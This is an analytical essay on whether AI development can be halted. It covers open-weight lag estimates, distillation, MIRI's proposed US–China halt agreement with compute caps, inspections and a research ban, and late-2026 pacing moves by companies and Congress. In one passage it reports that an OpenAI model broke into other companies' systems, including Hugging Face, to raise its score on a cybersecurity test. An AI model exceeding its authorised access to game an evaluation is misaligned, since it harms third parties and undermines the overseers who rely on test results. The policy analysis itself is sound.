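Open-weight models are also the easiest way to follow the gap over time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026), Raschka compared them with proprietary models on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight release, he looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. The major releases since 2024 were mostly two to six months behind. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December.

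Other measurements show a similar or somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of capabilities. Barry puts the lag in cyberattack and defense skills at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One plausible reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to well-known tests. If so, the shorter estimates understate the lag.

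Most of these followers are Chinese. The timeline of important open-weight releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten between January 2025 and August 2026. Five Chinese companies made nine of them, and OpenAI made the other. Meta and the French company Mistral made all the releases it lists for 2023.

These lags indicate roughly how soon a follower could reach the point where a leader had stopped. In the MIRI report *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, they expected the next closest actor to need a couple of years.

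These estimates put numbers on Yudkowsky's argument. Two governments could apparently cause about four times as much delay as one. But a developer that caught up with the 2025 frontier would still not have superintelligence. It would have to continue without anyone to copy, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long that would take.

### Borrowing from the leaders

How much that matters depends on how much the followers have been copying. One way to copy is distillation, which Lethality 4 does not mention. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This transfers part of what the stronger model learned for a small fraction of the original training cost.

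Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices, and company and government documents. It found that Chinese organizations were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, which could undercut American restrictions on chips. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers this use of American models the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

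Distillation both supports and weakens Yudkowsky's argument. It lets actors with fewer chips follow the leaders closely, so any dangerous ability that a leader puts on the market may soon appear elsewhere. But developers who rely on distillation need someone else's more capable model to learn from. If the leaders stopped, followers could keep learning from existing models only until they had roughly caught up. The short lags of 2026 may therefore overstate how fast followers would advance alone.

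The leaders have also become more secretive, which weakens Yudkowsky's premise that researchers keep publishing their improvements. The nonprofit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers." Laboratories also hold models back. Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score privately before releasing anything, which would make the true lag longer than the public one. But publication hasn't stopped, and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came with enough detail for Barnett to build his catalogue from them.

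### Faster progress at the front

METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimated speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and that it drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

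If only the leader speeds up, a follower will need longer to catch up once the leader stops. Suppose a follower is four months behind and keeps to the old pace while the leader doubles its own. After a year, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old rate and the follower has made one. If the leader then stops, the follower needs 16 months to catch up, instead of the four it would have needed a year earlier. But the leader would have spent that year getting closer to the danger, so this is hardly an argument for waiting to stop.

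The gap between released models has not widened like this so far. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. By then, Anthropic had been moving faster for about a year. Followers may be getting the same kind of help, since they can rent the leaders' models or download open ones that write code nearly as well. If so, the speed-up shortens both the time until the first dangerous system and the time from the first to the sixth.

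## Proposals to halt both hardware and research, 2025 to 2026

If followers can catch up within months, an agreement among the leaders must also bind everyone else and stop the cost of AGI from falling. MIRI's draft of such an agreement, published in November 2025, is the most detailed attempt so far to meet the exception in Lethality 4. It is meant to postpone superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all intellectual tasks, until people can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

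An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft sets up an international agency under a 15-country council that makes most decisions by majority vote. In the November agreement, the council starts with only the United States and China and acts by consensus. Each country also uses its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance, so neither has to trust an international body.

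### How the agreement would work

The two governments would sign first and then recruit others. Countries that joined could own AI chips under supervision, and those that refused could not legally buy any from members.

The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that it used only methods on an approved list. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards, since DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3. As a precedent for a limit below what countries already have, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

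Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents and place it under supervision. Large data centers could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

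Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to a supervised site, which the narrow supply chain makes easier. The agreement bans research into better chips but lets companies keep making existing ones, although the council can limit yearly production so that no country stockpiles chips and then leaves. This is looser than the complete halt Yudkowsky described in 2022. The agreement relies on inspectors being able to tell what the chips are doing. One method is to keep the connections between chips slow. Chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slow connections would hinder training but still allow finished models to run.

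The agreement would also restrict research on AI methods that could substantially improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation needed to train it. Officials would monitor and review some of this research and ban the rest. Work on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check for secret research, officials would interview scientists, track where they work, and put auditors inside high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum.

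A country could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, whereas the book's draft treaty required only a majority. The United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory, so they would depend heavily on their own intelligence about each other.

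If someone tries to build superintelligence anyway, members can impose sanctions, then use cyberattacks, and as a last resort destroy the hardware by force.

### Why restrict research as well as chips

*Why a research ban?*, on the book's website, cites the history of the transformer as a reason for a ban. A 2017 paper made it practical to train useful AI on specialized commercial chips. If another paper made it possible to train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, a halt would become much more intrusive and would fail sooner. The page's guess is that making it illegal to publish new algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and that the police and intelligence services would deal with the rest.

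The agreement's own numbers show how much depends on this. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in an 8-bit format. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of the 16-bit speed do about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume the 8-bit format and 50% utilization, so their times are shorter.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s, 16-bit, 40% use | Time on 16 H100s, 8-bit, 50% use |
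|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | Up to 18 days | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve | 18 days to 5 years | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 5 years | More than 2 years |

With the algorithms of 2025, the owner of an unsupervised cluster would need years to reach the ban's threshold. But suppose algorithms keep improving threefold a year, roughly the historical rate. After three years, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run with 27 times less computation, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s can do that in about ten weeks, or four weeks on the faster assumptions. The run would be far below the ban's threshold but would still need approval. Nobody supervises a cluster that small, so inspectors would have to rely on the owner to report the run. After a little over four years, the same capability would take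 less than 10²² FLOP, and the owner wouldn't have to report anything.

The council could lower the limits instead. To keep up, it would have to cut the limit on unsupervised clusters threefold every year as well, from 16 H100s to about 0.6 after three years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the limit would fall to the capacity of a single home computer after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. The United States and China would also have to agree on every cut, because the agency's director, acting alone, can change a limit for only thirty days.

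The threefold rate may be too high for small clusters, since much of the measured improvement seems to have benefited developers with very large training runs. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress. A research ban could be useful without stopping everyone. If it cut the rate of improvement to a tenth, the equivalent of three years' progress would take thirty years.

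### Objections and replies

Research is much harder to watch than chips. A single H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so a big data center is easier to notice than a few people working on an algorithm. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk about the draft treaty, Scher said verifying the research ban "looks pretty hard" and called it one of the plan's weak points.

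Scher and colleagues answer that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and that intelligence services would probably notice a large secret project. They concede that a small group with a new approach might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of recent innovations under a strict compute cap, which suggests that chip limits would not stop such a group either. Scher and colleagues' reply is fairly good for research that resembles today's, but much weaker for an unexpected new approach, which is the case that would matter most.

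Training methods may also change in ways the agreement's definitions don't cover. The agreement limits the computation used in training, rather than capabilities, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Since 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models compute for longer while they answer, which a training limit does not cover. The agency could rewrite the definitions and restrict what supervised chips may run, but it would have to notice the problem in time.

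This objection has become stronger since the agreement came out. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were probably too weak for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would be more invasive. By November 2026, METR was attributing most of the acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. An agreement signed now would need stricter rules than one signed in 2025, and it could not recall the open-weight models people have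 already downloaded.

Holdouts are another problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and acquired them too. The world has survived those four exceptions, but if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, it would not survive even one country building it.

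The agreement is meant to make it difficult for countries to stay out or leave. Members would deny outsiders chips and the machines to make them. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger clusters. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea. Scher also argued, much as Grace had, that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because it could kill its own builders, but that danger discourages only governments that believe in it.

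Some people who want to slow AI down complain that the agreement has no real exit plan. They would rather let developers continue under international control up to the strongest AI that people can safely contain, and use it for alignment research. They argue that a ban on most AI research would also slow alignment, and that an agreement meant to last for decades might collapse before anyone had solved the problem. Scher and colleagues do give conditions for lifting the halt, including several years of success in alignment research and a consensus that its methods work. They call relying on AI to do the research an irresponsible gamble, because early AGIs may be neither able to solve the problem nor trustworthy. The disagreement is largely about whether any AI is both strong enough to help and weak enough to control. Yudkowsky rejected a similar idea in 2022, when he argued that no weak pivotal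 act exists.

Enforcement could also lead to war. Members promise not to treat a justified strike on a data center as aggression, and the attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone, but countries outside the agreement have made no such promise. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents, but neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. If China or the United States broke the agreement, the other would face something much closer to the risk of nuclear war that Yudkowsky accepted in TIME.

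Scher and colleagues address the worry, raised by Belrose in 2023, that enforcement would concentrate power. They reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence if a company built one. The comparison is serious, but it will persuade fewer of the people who expect several companies to build superintelligence at nearly the same time.

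### Strategies that accept the spread

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also accept that many actors will be able to build dangerous AI, but they propose deterrence instead. If one country seemed about to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by striking its data centers. Knowing this, no country would try. The scheme needs no treaty, but each government has to see what the others are doing and judge correctly when a project has become intolerable. It also works best against large, visible targets. If algorithms keep improving and nobody restricts research, deterrence has the same problem as a fixed compute cap, because dangerous projects will need less and less hardware.

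Another response is to keep a lead and use it carefully. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. His view that nobody can stop AI development is close to the strong reading of Lethality 4. But he thinks developers can build AI safely, so he concludes that careful developers should stay ahead.

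The length of the lead limits how much caution this strategy allows. Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead might nearly be enough if alignment needs another year of work, but it clearly isn't if alignment needs many years.

A third group would strengthen defenses before dangerous abilities spread, for example by securing software and preparing for engineered pandemics. Scher and colleagues support this but doubt that it is enough. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may always favor attackers. In other fields, defenders might eventually win but suffer a disaster first. These defenses are also more useful against people who misuse AI than against a superintelligence that could invent a kind of attack nobody had prepared for.

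### What companies and lawmakers had tried by December 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on treaties about nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part and show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, doubted that the call was genuine.

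In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, and that developers might have to "pace" AI so that society could prepare. The same month, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, but did not call for a pause itself. The signatories said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

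Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's September essay. Dave Karpf objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was winning the race and that the industry should not regulate itself. After Anthropic temporarily slowed some of its work, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that he wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify at every leading company.

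Anthropic went further in November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said no incident had caused the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

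Anthropic's delay of its training run may have been substantial for its competitive position, but it probably did little to postpone dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The figure is so low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. This is Lethality 4 on a small scale, except that the company delaying its training run also keeps improving the methods.

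Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Waiting works better than postponing one training run because it applies to every new model. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even the 60-day version would add only 126 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing could provide.

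Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race. This reverses the usual argument that one country should wait for the other. The American lead is short, and how much of it a pause would give up depends on how quickly China responds. The two governments held talks in July 2026, but the subjects included their rivalry over AI. Reuters reported that Chinese officials at the talks defended distillation as a standard technique.

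Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, none of which had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

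The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to addressing Yudkowsky's argument because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. As a national law, it could slow the leading American developers but could not stop developers elsewhere from catching up. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would begin in mid-2028, after the year when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers.
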